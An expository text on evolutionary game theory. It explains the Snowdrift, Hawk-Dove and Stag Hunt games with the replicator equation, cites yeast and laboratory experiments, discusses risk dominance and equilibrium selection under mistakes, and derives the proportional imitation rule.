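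The equation for this example has an exact solution, and the table follows it from two opposite starts.

| Time | Share from 1% | Average payoff | Share from 99% | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

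The first population grows richer as cooperators spread and the second grows poorer as defectors spread, until both approach an average payoff of 0.75. At the equilibrium a cooperator earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and a defector earns 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, while everyone would earn 1 if all cooperated. Snowdrift thus keeps part of the Prisoner's Dilemma's problem. The average payoff at the equilibrium is always x_e T, and it falls short of 1 by

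(1 − S)(T − 1)/(S + T − 1)

which is positive everywhere inside the Snowdrift square.

Full cooperation is not always the best a population could do, though. The average payoff at a share x is x² + (S + T)x(1 − x). If S + T is at most 2, this rises all the way to x = 1. If S + T exceeds 2, a mixed pair out-earns two cooperators, and the average peaks at a share below 1:

x = (S + T)/[2(S + T − 1)]

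With S = 0.8 and T = 1.8, for example, the average payoff peaks at 1.06, when 81% of the population cooperates. Under the replicator equation, the population settles at 50% cooperators, where the average is 0.9. A few defectors would raise the average above its level under full cooperation, but selection produces too many of them. The same is true throughout the part of the square above the diagonal, because the equilibrium share of cooperators is below the share that maximizes the average payoff whenever S is less than T.

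### Yeast that share their sugar

Baker's yeast prefers simple sugars such as glucose, but it can live on table sugar if it makes invertase, an enzyme that splits table sugar into glucose and fructose. The reaction happens near the cell wall, and a cell captures only about 1% of the simple sugars it releases, according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a 2013 commentary. The rest diffuses away to other cells. Making invertase takes metabolic resources, so producers are cooperators, and a strain without the enzyme can live on the sugars they release.

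In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden (2009) grew cooperator and defector strains together in well-mixed cultures, starting from different proportions. The defectors could invade a population of cooperators, as they would in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But over a wide range of conditions the cooperators could also invade a population of defectors, and the cultures converged on a mixture of both. The researchers could shift the final outcome by changing the cost of cooperation or the amount of glucose in the medium.

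A linear game cannot easily account for this. Suppose a cell's payoff is the sugar it receives, minus a cost k if it is a producer. A producer keeps 1% of what it releases, and everyone receives the same share of the rest. The advantage of cooperators is then 0.01 − k, however many there are. Such payoffs are additive, so the game can only be Harmony or a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Gore and colleagues explained the coexistence by non-linear benefits. A starving cell gains a great deal from a little sugar, and a well-fed one gains almost nothing from a little more. To see the effect, let the benefit be the sugar supply raised to the power 0.15, with the supply in an all-producer culture set to 1. The payoff advantage of cooperators becomes

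g(x) = (0.01 + 0.99x)^0.15 − (0.99x)^0.15 − k

A cooperator's payoff advantage over a defector is about 0.50 − k when cooperators are very rare, because the 1% of its sugar that a cooperator keeps is then all the sugar available. The advantage falls to about 0.0015 − k when cooperators are very common, so any cost k between 0.0015 and 0.50 gives a stable mixture. Cooperators settle at about 24% of the population when the cost is 0.005 and at about 4% when it is 0.02.

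Here g is a steep curve instead of a straight line, so the formula for x_e no longer works, although the values of g at the two ends still show that each strategy can invade the other. At a cost of 0.005, a straight line between the same two ends would cross zero at 99% cooperators instead of 24%. The yeast cultures therefore support Snowdrift's qualitative prediction, a mixture that populations approach from either side, much better than they support its formula. Growth differences unrelated to the shared sugar may also explain some of the coexistence.

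Glucose suppresses ordinary yeast's production of invertase, so the cells make the enzyme mainly when others are not supplying them with sugar. Gore and colleagues point out that this conditional cooperation is the best strategy in a Snowdrift game, where a driver should shovel only if the other does not.

In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found that yeast populations containing both invertase producers and non-producers could outperform producers alone, so universal cooperation is not always best for the group. One reason is that cells use sugar inefficiently when it is abundant, so extra invertase is partly wasted. The result resembles a game with S + T above 2, but it is not a clean example because it also depended on producers receiving more of the sugar than non-producers, which does not happen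 in a perfectly mixed population.

### Hawks and doves

Biologists first studied this kind of mixture in animal fights. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals with dangerous weapons so often hold back. Male snakes of many species, for instance, wrestle each other without using their fangs. Maynard Smith and Price looked for an explanation based on the advantage to individuals, whereas the usual explanation at the time was that restraint is good for the species.

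They programmed five ways of fighting and simulated 2,000 contests between each pair. Winning was worth 60 points, a serious injury cost 100, and a short contest earned up to 20 for the time and energy saved. A "Hawk" always attacked dangerously until it was injured or its opponent fled. A "Mouse" never did, and it fled at once from a dangerous attack. Their average payoffs were:

| Average payoff to | against a Mouse | against a Hawk |
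|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29 | 19.5 |
| Hawk | 80 | −19.5 |

If the Mouse counts as the cooperator, the payoffs have the Snowdrift order T > R > S > P. A Mouse scores 39 points more than a Hawk would against a Hawk, and 51 points fewer than a Hawk would against a Mouse. In a population of only these two types, they therefore earn the same when 39/(39 + 51), or 43%, of the population are Mice. With all five strategies present, the simulations instead favoured "Retaliators", which fight conventionally but answer a dangerous attack in kind, or a close variant that occasionally tests its opponent. A mixture of Hawks and Mice would not last among the five, because both types earn about 24 points in it, while a "Bully", which attacks dangerously but gives way if its opponent fights back, would earn about 37.

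The familiar two-strategy version, now called the Hawk-Dove game, appears in a later paper, *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976). Two animals compete for a prize worth V. Two Doves only display, and each wins half the time. A Hawk takes the prize from a Dove, which retreats unharmed. Two Hawks fight until one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by L.

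| Payoff to | against a Dove | against a Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | V/2 | 0 |
| Hawk | V | (V − L)/2 |

Subtracting (V − L)/2 from every Hawk-Dove payoff and dividing by L/2 gives S = 1 − V/L and T = 1 + V/L. This is the cost-benefit Snowdrift with V/L in place of c/(2b − c), so the Hawk-Dove game lies on the same diagonal, and the equilibrium share of Hawks is V/L. When the prize is worth half the loss from an injury, the game is the same as the drivers' game with b = 3 and c = 2. If the prize is worth more than the loss from an injury, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma and everyone fights.

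### Two types or one type that varies

So far each individual has always played the same strategy. Maynard Smith and Parker note that the same mixture could also arise if all individuals were identical and each chose at random every time, fighting with probability V/L.

The replicator equation leads to the same share in both cases. If all residents of a population cooperate with probability p, a mutant that cooperates with probability q earns (q − p)g(p) more than they do. In the example with g(p) = 0.5 − p, suppose p is 0.3. A mutant with q = 0.35 earns 0.01 more than the residents and spreads, as does any mutant that cooperates more than they do. When p is above 0.5, mutants that cooperate less have the advantage. Hauert (2004), in *Well-mixed populations*, uses this argument to show that small mutations move the probability step by step to the equilibrium, and illustrates it with a simulated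 population of 10,000 individuals who initially cooperate 1% of the time on average.

When the population cooperates half the time, g is zero and every value of q earns the same payoff. Half of the individuals could always cooperate and the other half never, everyone could cooperate with probability 0.5, or half could cooperate with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8. An observer who measures only the overall share of cooperation cannot distinguish these populations.

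In a small population, a mix of fixed types differs from a population of individuals who choose at random. If six of 12 individuals always cooperate and six always defect, each meets the opposite type in six of its 11 possible encounters, or about 55%, because it never meets itself. If all 12 cooperate with probability 0.5, opposite choices meet 50% of the time. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, studied a series of models, including a finite Hawk-Dove game, and found that natural selection acts on the two arrangements in subtly different ways. A finite population of fixed types will also eventually lose one type by chance, though Hauert notes that this can take extremely long unless the population is very small.

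### When individuals have different roles

The mixture depends on individuals being unable to tell who should give way. Suppose that in every contest one animal found the prize first and the other came later, and that both know it. Maynard Smith and Parker show that the random mixture is then no longer stable, even if being first gives no advantage in the fight. Instead, two rules are stable, one in which the discoverer fights and the latecomer retreats, and one in which they do the reverse.

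For example, when S = 0.5 and T = 1.5 and everyone defects as discoverer and cooperates as latecomer, each individual earns 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half, an average of 1. A mutant that ignores its role and cooperates with probability 1/2 averages 1.25 as discoverer and 0.25 as latecomer, or 0.75 overall. The rule therefore resists this mutant, and it raises the average payoff to that of full cooperation.

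A similar change happens if there are two separate populations whose members meet only each other. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of cooperators in the two populations. What pays in one population now depends on the other's share:

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁)g(x₂)

dx₂/dt = x₂(1 − x₂)g(x₁)

Suppose both populations are at x_e, and by chance the first gains a few defectors while the second gains a few cooperators. Members of the first population now meet more cooperators, so defecting has the higher payoff and defectors increase. Members of the second meet more defectors, so cooperating has the higher payoff and cooperators increase. The gap between the populations grows until one consists entirely of defectors and the other of cooperators. Near x_e, the gap grows at the same rate as a deviation shrinks in a single population. This divergence cannot happen in a single population because everyone there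 faces the same mix of partners.

### The Hawk-Dove game in a laboratory

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this difference on people. Two Doves earned 9 each, two Hawks earned nothing, and when a Dove met a Hawk, the Dove earned 3 and the Hawk 15. These payoffs normalise to S = 1/3 and T = 5/3, so a single population should settle at one third Doves and two thirds Hawks.

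Eight groups of students, seven of 12 and one of 10, played 20 two-minute periods. Students could switch strategy at any moment and saw their current payoff and their opponents' average choice on a screen. In ten periods, each student played against everyone else in the group. In the other ten, the software split the group in half, and each student played only against the opposite half. The students were told about both arrangements but never which one was in use. Each student's first choice in every period was random, to keep them from continuing where they had left off.

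The table compares the predictions with the estimates for the end of a period.

| | One population: predicted | One population: found | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks among all players | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Difference in Hawk share between the halves | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
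| Inequality of earnings (Gini coefficient, 0 = equal) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

In a single population, the predicted difference of 21 points is what chance alone would produce between two halves of six players each. The single population reached the predicted share of Hawks within seconds and stayed there, although all 12 players would have earned far more if everyone had played Dove. With two populations, one half became increasingly Hawkish and the other increasingly Dovish, even though complete separation would leave the Doves with a fifth of what the Hawks earn. Separation was incomplete after two minutes, with one or two players on the Dovish side still playing Hawk and about one on the Hawkish side still playing Dove.

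Continuous play seems to have made a difference. In an earlier study by Daniel Friedman, players made 10 to 16 simultaneous choices, and two separate populations came within one player of the predicted division in only 14% of cases. Other details of the 2011 experiment fit the theory of a mixture well. Only about 60% of players in the single population were using the strategy with the higher payoff at any moment, because the two payoffs were almost equal. Players also tended to specialise as Hawks or Doves instead of switching at random, so the mixture consisted largely of different types.

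Any rule by which strategies with higher payoffs become more common predicts the same mixture in one population and the same division in two, so the experiment does not favor the replicator equation over other such rules. The replicator equation also predicts that the half with more Hawks at the start will become the Hawkish one. Oprea and colleagues found that the random start mattered only if it put one half above two thirds Hawks and the other below. In 19 periods with a less clear-cut start, the halves returned to their roles from the previous period 16 times, including 10 of the 11 times when the replicator equation predicted a swap. A likely reason is players' memory of earlier periods, which the equation leaves out.

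Later experiments tested cases between the two arrangements. In *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk-dove games*, players earn part of their payoff against their own group and part against another. By the equations above, the mixture becomes unstable once more than half of the payoff comes from the other group. The paper's replicator analysis also predicts a third region, between mixing and full separation, that is absent from both standard arrangements, and the data largely agree with the theory. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the approach to 48 variants of coupled 2×2 games, where the theory again largely held, with some systematic deviations.

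Human error explains part of the remaining discrepancy. *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game* (Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez, 2017) adds noise to the players' choices in the model. Noise makes the separation between two groups less extreme, which would fit the 60-point difference that Oprea and colleagues found. It should also reduce Hawkish play when the groups mix, because random choices move the share of Hawks from two thirds towards one half. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez found both effects in their data, but Oprea and colleagues found no shortage of Hawks in their single population.

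## Stag Hunt: the outcome depends on the starting share

In Snowdrift each strategy does better when it is rare. In the Stag Hunt each does better when it is common, so the arrows point the other way:

| x = 0 | Shares below x_e | x_e | Shares above x_e | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ● | ← ← ← | ○ | → → → | ● |

The mixed equilibrium is now a dividing line instead of a destination. Hauert calls this bistability, because both ends are stable.

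### Rousseau's hunters

The game takes its name from a scene in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's 1755 *Discourse on the Origins of Inequality*. A group of early humans hunts a deer, all knowing that the hunt fails if anyone leaves his post. Then a hare runs past one of them. Rousseau has no doubt that the man would chase it and, in the translation that the John Templeton Foundation quotes, would care "very little" that his companions had lost their prey.

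In *The Stag Hunt*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Skyrms (2001) points out that the story leaves many questions open, such as what a hare and a share of the deer are worth. In the 2003 book of the same title, which begins with this address, he fills these gaps by assuming that the chance of catching a hare does not depend on what others do and that a deer is worth much more than a hare.

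Suppose two hunters meet, a hare is worth h, and each hunter's share of a deer is worth s. A hare hunter always earns h. A deer hunter earns s only if the partner also hunts deer, so deer hunters earn xs on average, where x is the fraction of the population that hunts deer. They earn more than hare hunters when x is above h/s. If a share of the deer is worth four hares, cooperation spreads once more than a quarter of the population hunts deer.

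In this version T equals P, which places the game on the left edge of the S-T plane. The games in the interior of the Stag Hunt square have a T above P, for instance because two people chasing hares get in each other's way:

| Payoff to a hunter who | if the other hunts deer | if the other chases hares |
|---|---|---|
| hunts deer (cooperates) | 6 | 0 |
| chases hares (defects) | 5 | 2 |

Subtracting 2 and dividing by 4 gives S = −0.5 and T = 0.75.

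### A threshold at two thirds

Cooperators' payoff advantage in this game is g(x) = −0.5 + 0.75x, which is zero at x = 2/3. When 60% of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.40 on average and a defector 0.45, so cooperation eventually dies out. At 70%, a cooperator earns 0.55 and a defector 0.525, so cooperation takes over. The first population ends with an average payoff of 0 and the second with 1 (2 and 6 in the original units).

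The replicator equation for the game is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(0.75x − 0.5)

Close to the threshold x(1 − x) is about 2/9, and multiplying this by the slope of 0.75 gives 1/6. A small deviation from x_e therefore grows at a rate of 1/6 and doubles every 4.2 time units. The equation has an exact solution, which gives the time until 99% of the population plays the same strategy:

| Starting share of cooperators | Winning strategy | Time until it reaches 99% |
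|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Defect | 8.9 |
| 0.60 | Defect | 18.3 |
| 0.66 | Defect | 31.6 |
| 0.666 | Defect | 45.4 |
| 0.67 | Cooperate | 40.7 |
| 0.70 | Cooperate | 26.5 |
| 0.90 | Cooperate | 11.0 |

Each tenfold reduction in the distance from the threshold adds about 14 time units. Someone who only briefly watched the population that starts at 0.666 could easily mistake it for a Snowdrift population at its stable mixture.

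The threshold has a simple meaning in terms of the two losses that a player risks. A player who cooperates while the other defects loses −S compared with defecting too. A player who defects while the other cooperates loses 1 − T compared with cooperating too. The formula for x_e then becomes

x_e = (−S)/[(−S) + (1 − T)]

which is the first loss as a fraction of both. In the example it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25). When the loss from cooperating alone shrinks to zero, so does the threshold, and the game turns into Harmony. When the loss from defecting alone shrinks to zero, the threshold rises to 1 and the game turns into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

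Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, give two examples that differ only in S. Both have T = −1 and the same two pure equilibria with the same payoffs. With S = −1 the threshold is one third, so cooperating is better even if the partner is almost twice as likely to defect as to cooperate. With S = −100 the threshold is 98%, so defecting is better if the partner has more than about a 2% chance of defecting.

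### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists have long disagreed about which of the two equilibria rational players would choose. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two criteria in 1988. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives the players more than the other does. It is risk-dominant if its strategy earns more against a partner who is equally likely to choose either option.

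With R = 1 and P = 0, full cooperation is payoff-dominant in every Stag Hunt. Against a partner who chooses at random, a cooperator earns (1 + S)/2 and a defector earns T/2, so cooperation is risk-dominant only if

1 + S > T

In a well-mixed population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, everyone is initially equally likely to meet either type. So from x0 = 1/2, cooperation takes over if 1 + S > T and dies out if 1 + S < T. The first condition holds exactly when the threshold share of cooperators is below one half. On the S-T plane, the line between the two outcomes is the diagonal of the Stag Hunt square from the lower left to the upper right. The area of the square that ends in cooperation changes with the starting share.

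In the hunt with S = −0.5 and T = 0.75, defection is risk-dominant because 1 + S = 0.5 is less than T. If a failed deer hunt did less harm, with S = −0.2, cooperation would be risk-dominant (0.8 > 0.75), the threshold share of cooperators would fall to 44%, and a population that started with half cooperators would end up cooperating. A third threshold, the one-third rule, applies to a single mutant in a finite population.

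### How a Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt

Some Prisoner's Dilemmas turn into Stag Hunts when the same partners play repeatedly. One example is a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, in which each pair continues to another round with probability 0.8, for an average of five rounds. One type always defects. The other plays grim, which cooperates until the partner defects and defects from then on. Two grim players each earn 2 per round, or 10 in total on average. When a grim player meets a defector, the grim player loses 1 and the defector gains 3 in the first round, and neither earns anything later. Two defectors earn nothing.

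Dividing by 10 gives S = −0.1 and T = 0.3, a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 12.5%. If the pair continues to another round only half the time, the total for two grim players drops to 4 and the threshold rises to 50%. Repetition therefore makes cooperation a second stable state without guaranteeing it, and longer relationships lower the starting share of grim players needed to reach it.

Dal Bó and Fréchette applied this reasoning to data from 15 articles on laboratory experiments with repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Cooperation was rare when grim was not risk-dominant, regardless of the exact threshold. When grim was risk-dominant, people cooperated more often at lower thresholds.

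### Three games with the same threshold

Roca and colleagues note that researchers tend to find Prisoner's Dilemmas and Snowdrift games in biology and Stag Hunts in economics. Economic examples of the Stag Hunt include bank runs and new technologies that need a minimum number of users. Economists have also run most of the experiments on the Stag Hunt, paying participants according to their choices.

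Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three games that all have a threshold of 0.8 but differ in how much more a player earns by choosing the better strategy. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 rounds, with a random partner each round. The table shows the payoffs alongside choices from the first eight rounds, which Dal Bó and colleagues collected. The last row also includes eight groups from a later experiment whose game has the same S and T.

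| S | T | Gain from defecting when half of the others cooperate | Cooperators in round 1 | Cooperators in round 8 | Lowest and highest group in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −1 | 3 | 53% | 31% | 0% and 75% |
| −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 70% | 55% | 13% and 88% |
| −0.36 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 75% | 71% | 38% and 100% |

All three starting shares were below 0.8, and cooperation fell in all three games, as the replicator equation predicts. It fell most where the gain from defecting was largest. But the groups soon differed, and after eight rounds of the middle game one group had a single cooperator while another had seven.

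The games differ in how safe defection is as well as in the gain from a best reply, so the design could not separate the two effects. In the first game a cooperator earns between −8 and 1 and a defector between −1 and 0, so the defector's payoff range is one-ninth as wide. In the third game it is only a third narrower. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, the later experiment in the table, separated them. A larger gain from a best reply had no effect on how often people chose each strategy if the relative riskiness stayed the same. Making defection relatively safer, with the gain held constant, sharply increased defection. The experiment did confirm that a larger gain makes people choose best replies more often and respond more to what happened in earlier rounds.

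Multiplying all payoffs by the same number raises the gain from a best reply but changes only the speed of the replicator dynamics, which agrees with the finding about gains. The effect of relative riskiness is harder to explain, because under the equation payoffs can affect the outcome only through the threshold and the starting share, and the threshold was the same. Riskiness probably changes the starting share. The equation takes x0 as given, but people look at the payoffs before they first choose, and in Battalio and colleagues' games they cooperated less in the first round where cooperation was riskier.

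### Does the starting share predict the end?

Dal Bó and colleagues obtained data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 participants in 90 sessions. These cover 14 different games after normalisation. Comparing each game's threshold with its share of cooperators in round 1 gives a simple test of the replicator equation. In nine games the share started below the threshold, and it had fallen by round 8 in all of them. In the other five it started above the threshold. It rose in three of these, stayed at 90% in one, and fell from 73% to 53% in the last, where the threshold was 69%.

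Dal Bó and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in which 70 students at Brown University played 16 Stag Hunts side by side on one screen for 15 rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. Each table cell gives the percentage of cooperators in rounds 1 and 15, with the threshold in brackets. Games with a negative T lie outside the unit square, but full cooperation and full defection are still both stable.

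| | S = −0.67 | S = −1 | S = −1.33 | S = −1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.83 | 60 → 50 (80) | 51 → 21 (86) | 39 → 11 (89) | 40 → 9 (91) |
| T = 0.17 | 73 → 84 (44) | 56 → 36 (55) | 47 → 20 (62) | 44 → 10 (67) |
| T = −0.5 | 84 → 96 (31) | 74 → 80 (40) | 59 → 40 (47) | 43 → 19 (53) |
| T = −1.17 | 84 → 97 (24) | 81 → 96 (32) | 73 → 91 (38) | 63 → 57 (43) |

The threshold predicts the direction of change in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, cooperation started 1 to 19 points above the threshold and still fell. Averaging across sessions hides part of the explanation. In the game at the lower right, cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another, so the average doesn't describe where the groups started or ended.

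Risk dominance predicts cooperation less well than the threshold does. Cooperation is risk-dominant wherever the threshold is below 50%. That includes the game with T = −0.5 and S = −1.33, yet cooperation there ended at 40%, lower than in the game at the upper left, where defection is risk-dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to cooperate, but that cooperation becomes more common as its basin of attraction grows. Paying participants in lottery tickets, which removes the influence of their attitudes to risk, made almost no difference.

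Students who played only the game with S = −1.33 and T = 0.17 cooperated more from the first round than those who played it alongside 15 other games, and the gap widened as cooperation rose to high levels. The payoffs and the 62% threshold were the same in both versions. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that a more complicated task makes people cautious, but students who played a single game with five options behaved like those who had two.

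### Rare mistakes

Under the replicator equation, a population that reaches either end stays there forever. Real individuals, however, occasionally play the strategy that earns less. A single mistake has little effect, because the individual who makes it earns less than the others and its strategy disappears again. But enough mistakes in the same round can push the population across the threshold, and the payoff differences then move it to the other end.

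*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which mistakes, or mutations, can happen in every period. Such a population never settles permanently. In a Stag Hunt, the share of time it spends at the risk-dominant equilibrium approaches 100% as the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

Full cooperation and full defection differ in how many mistakes it takes to leave them. Consider 20 hunters with S = −0.5 and T = 0.75 who each play everyone else in every round. After each round, all of them switch to whichever strategy earned more on average, except those who make a mistake. Hunting deer earns more if at least 15 of the 20 do it. (The threshold is a little above two thirds because nobody plays against themselves.) Leaving full cooperation therefore takes six simultaneous mistakes, and leaving full defection takes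 15. If each hunter errs 1% of the time, full cooperation lasts about 29 million rounds on average, and full defection about 7 × 10²⁵.

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, changed one detail and reached the opposite result. In their model, each individual meets a random partner instead of playing everyone, and the population responds to the payoffs the two strategies actually earned in those meetings. In the long run, the population settles on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and it gets there relatively fast.

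Suppose that all 20 hunters chase hares and two of them switch to deer by mistake. If those two meet each other, which has a 1 in 19 chance, both earn 1 and everyone else earns 0, so the whole population hunts deer in the next round. Two mistakes can be enough in a population of any size, provided the two hunters meet. Switching the other way, from all 20 hunting deer to all hunting hares, takes at least three mistakes. If three deer hunters switch to hares and each meets a deer hunter, the three earn 0.75 each, while the remaining deer hunters average 0.74. With only two switchers, the remaining deer hunters average 0.83 and still do better than the hare hunters.

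The table compares the two ways of matching for these 20 hunters.

| | Everyone plays everyone | One random partner per round |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes needed to leave full defection | 15 | 2 |
| Mistakes needed to leave full cooperation | 6 | 3 |
| Average wait to leave full defection, 1% mistakes | 7 × 10²⁵ rounds | 1,000 rounds |
| Average wait to leave full cooperation, 1% mistakes | 29 million rounds | 1,200 rounds |
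| Average wait to leave full defection, 0.1% mistakes | 6 × 10⁴⁰ rounds | 100,000 rounds |
| Average wait to leave full cooperation, 0.1% mistakes | 3 × 10¹³ rounds | 1.1 million rounds |

With random partners and a 1% mistake rate, the population spends only about 54% of its time in full cooperation. The advantage becomes clear only when mistakes are rarer. At a rate of 0.1%, the population spends 91% of its time in full cooperation.

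### How long is the long run?

If everyone plays everyone, the wait grows steeply with population size. With 200 hunters instead of 20, it takes 66 simultaneous mistakes to leave full cooperation, which at a mistake rate of 1% happens less than once in 10⁷⁸ rounds on average. Unless the population is very small, the starting share therefore decides the outcome for as long as anyone could observe it. More frequent mistakes shorten the wait. At a rate of 10%, the 20 hunters leave full cooperation after about 90 rounds on average, but then need about 100 billion rounds to leave full defection.

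Random matching shortens the wait, but whether it favours cooperation depends on the size of the population. Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, shows that in very small populations the risk-dominant strategy wins again. A single hare hunter among five deer hunters earns 0.75, while the deer hunters average 0.7 because one of them came home with nothing, so one mistake is enough to end cooperation. This happens whenever the population is smaller than

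(2 − S − T)/(1 − T)

The limit is 7 in the example, but it can be much larger if a defector earns almost as much as a cooperator when the partner cooperates. With T = 0.99 and the same S, it is 151.

Miękisz also finds that the risk-dominant strategy prevails again in very large populations if the rate of mistakes is low but fixed and individuals reconsider their strategies one at a time. With many pairs in each round, chance averages out, so the deer hunters' actual payoffs stay close to those expected from their share of the population. And a lucky meeting can lead only one individual to switch before partners change again.

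More rounds between changes of strategy have a similar effect. In the group of 20, two mistaken deer hunters who play a single round need to meet once, which has a probability of 1 in 19. If they play 10 rounds before anyone changes strategy, they need to meet in at least four of them to come out ahead, and the probability is about 1 in 800. With 100 rounds it is about 1 in 10²¹. (When few games are played between changes of strategy, the threshold itself can also shift.)

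The probability of such luck is above zero for any finite number of rounds, so Robson and Vega-Redondo's result holds for any such number, provided that mistakes are rare enough. Mailath and colleagues' result needs an infinite number of rounds. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009), in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, trace the conflict to the order of limits. In the example, defection wins if the number of rounds goes to infinity before mistakes become vanishingly rare, and cooperation wins if the order is reversed. Which order better describes a real population depends on how often mistakes occur compared with lucky draws.

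The order matters so much because everyone switches at once to the strategy with the higher payoff, however small the difference. Ellison and colleagues show that the order stops mattering if the response to payoffs is gradual and the lower-payoff strategy sometimes spreads, as in the Moran process.

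## A finite population in discrete time: proportional imitation on a complete network

If each individual has its own fixed neighbours, the share of cooperators alone no longer determines what a cooperator or a defector earns, so researchers have to simulate the individuals. A simulation can hold only a finite number of them and updates their strategies in discrete steps.

A simulation on a network differs from the replicator equation in its links, finite population and discrete time steps. To isolate the effect of the links, researchers run the same program on a complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone else. If that run agrees with the replicator equation, the finite population and discrete steps have little effect, and a different result on another network comes from its links.

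### Copying in proportion to the payoff difference

The standard program uses the proportional imitation rule, also called the replicator rule. In each step, every individual plays the game once with each neighbour and adds up its payoffs. It then looks at one neighbour, chosen at random. If the neighbour earned no more than it did, it keeps its strategy. If the neighbour earned more, it copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

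(π_j − π_i)/Φ

where π_i is the individual's own total and π_j the neighbour's. The normaliser Φ keeps the probability from exceeding 1. Roca and colleagues set it to

Φ = max(k_i, k_j) × [max(1, T) − min(0, S)]

where k_i and k_j are the numbers of neighbours of the two individuals. The bracket is the gap between the highest and the lowest payoff in the game. Multiplied by the larger number of neighbours, it gives an upper limit for the difference between two totals.

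On a complete network of N individuals, everyone has N − 1 neighbours. Dividing both totals by N − 1 turns them into average payoffs per game, and the copying probability becomes the difference between the two averages divided by

M = max(1, T) − min(0, S)

M equals 1 in Harmony, T in Snowdrift, 1 − S in the Stag Hunt and T − S in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it lies between 1 and 3 on the four unit squares.

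In the Snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, M is 1.5. If 2,000 people in a population of 10,000 cooperate, a cooperator earns 0.6 per game on average and a defector 0.3. About 1,600 of the 8,000 defectors compare their payoff with a cooperator's, and each of these switches with probability 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. About 320 defectors therefore become cooperators, and the share of cooperators rises from 20% to 23.2% in one step.

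### From the rule to the equation

The general calculation has the same form. Suppose cooperators earn more, so g(x) is positive. A share 1 − x of the population defects, each defector looks at a cooperator with probability x, and it then switches with probability g(x)/M. Cooperators never switch, because the defectors they see earn less. If defectors earn more, the roles are reversed, and cooperators switch at the rate x(1 − x) times −g(x)/M. In both cases the expected change in the share of cooperators per step is

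x(1 − x)g(x)/M

This is the replicator equation with time rescaled so that one step corresponds to 1/M time units. In the Snowdrift example, cooperators rise from 1% to 48% of the population in 20 time units, or about 30 steps.

The formula is very slightly off in a finite population, because nobody plays against themselves. A cooperator has one cooperating partner fewer than a defector has, so its exact payoff advantage is

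[N g(x) − 1]/(N − 1)

In a group of ten with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, the two strategies earn the same when four individuals cooperate, one fewer than half the group. Each cooperator then earns 3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6, and each defector earns 4 × 1.5 = 6. In a population of 10,000, they earn the same at 4,999 cooperators, and the difference from one half no longer matters.

On a complete network, all cooperators earn the same payoff, and so do all defectors. Individuals copy only those who earn more, so at most one type can switch at any moment. Chance affects how many individuals switch in a step, but not the direction of change. The Snowdrift population stops changing at 4,999 cooperators, because both types then earn the same. Under the Moran process, by contrast, a strategy that earns less can still spread by chance.

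### Why in proportion?

According to Roca and colleagues, the physicist Dirk Helbing was the first to show that imitation between individuals can produce the replicator equation for a population. He modelled meetings between people much as physicists model collisions between gas molecules. *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions* (1992) distinguishes imitation, avoidance and compromise, and obtains the replicator equation as a special case of imitation.

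The economist Karl Schlag arrived at the same rule by asking how people ought to imitate. In *Why Imitate, and If So, How?* (Schlag, 1998), individuals repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs, and between choices each may see how one other individual did. They have little memory and don't know how the payoffs are distributed. Schlag looked for rules that raise expected payoffs whatever the distribution. The best of these is to copy someone who did better, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

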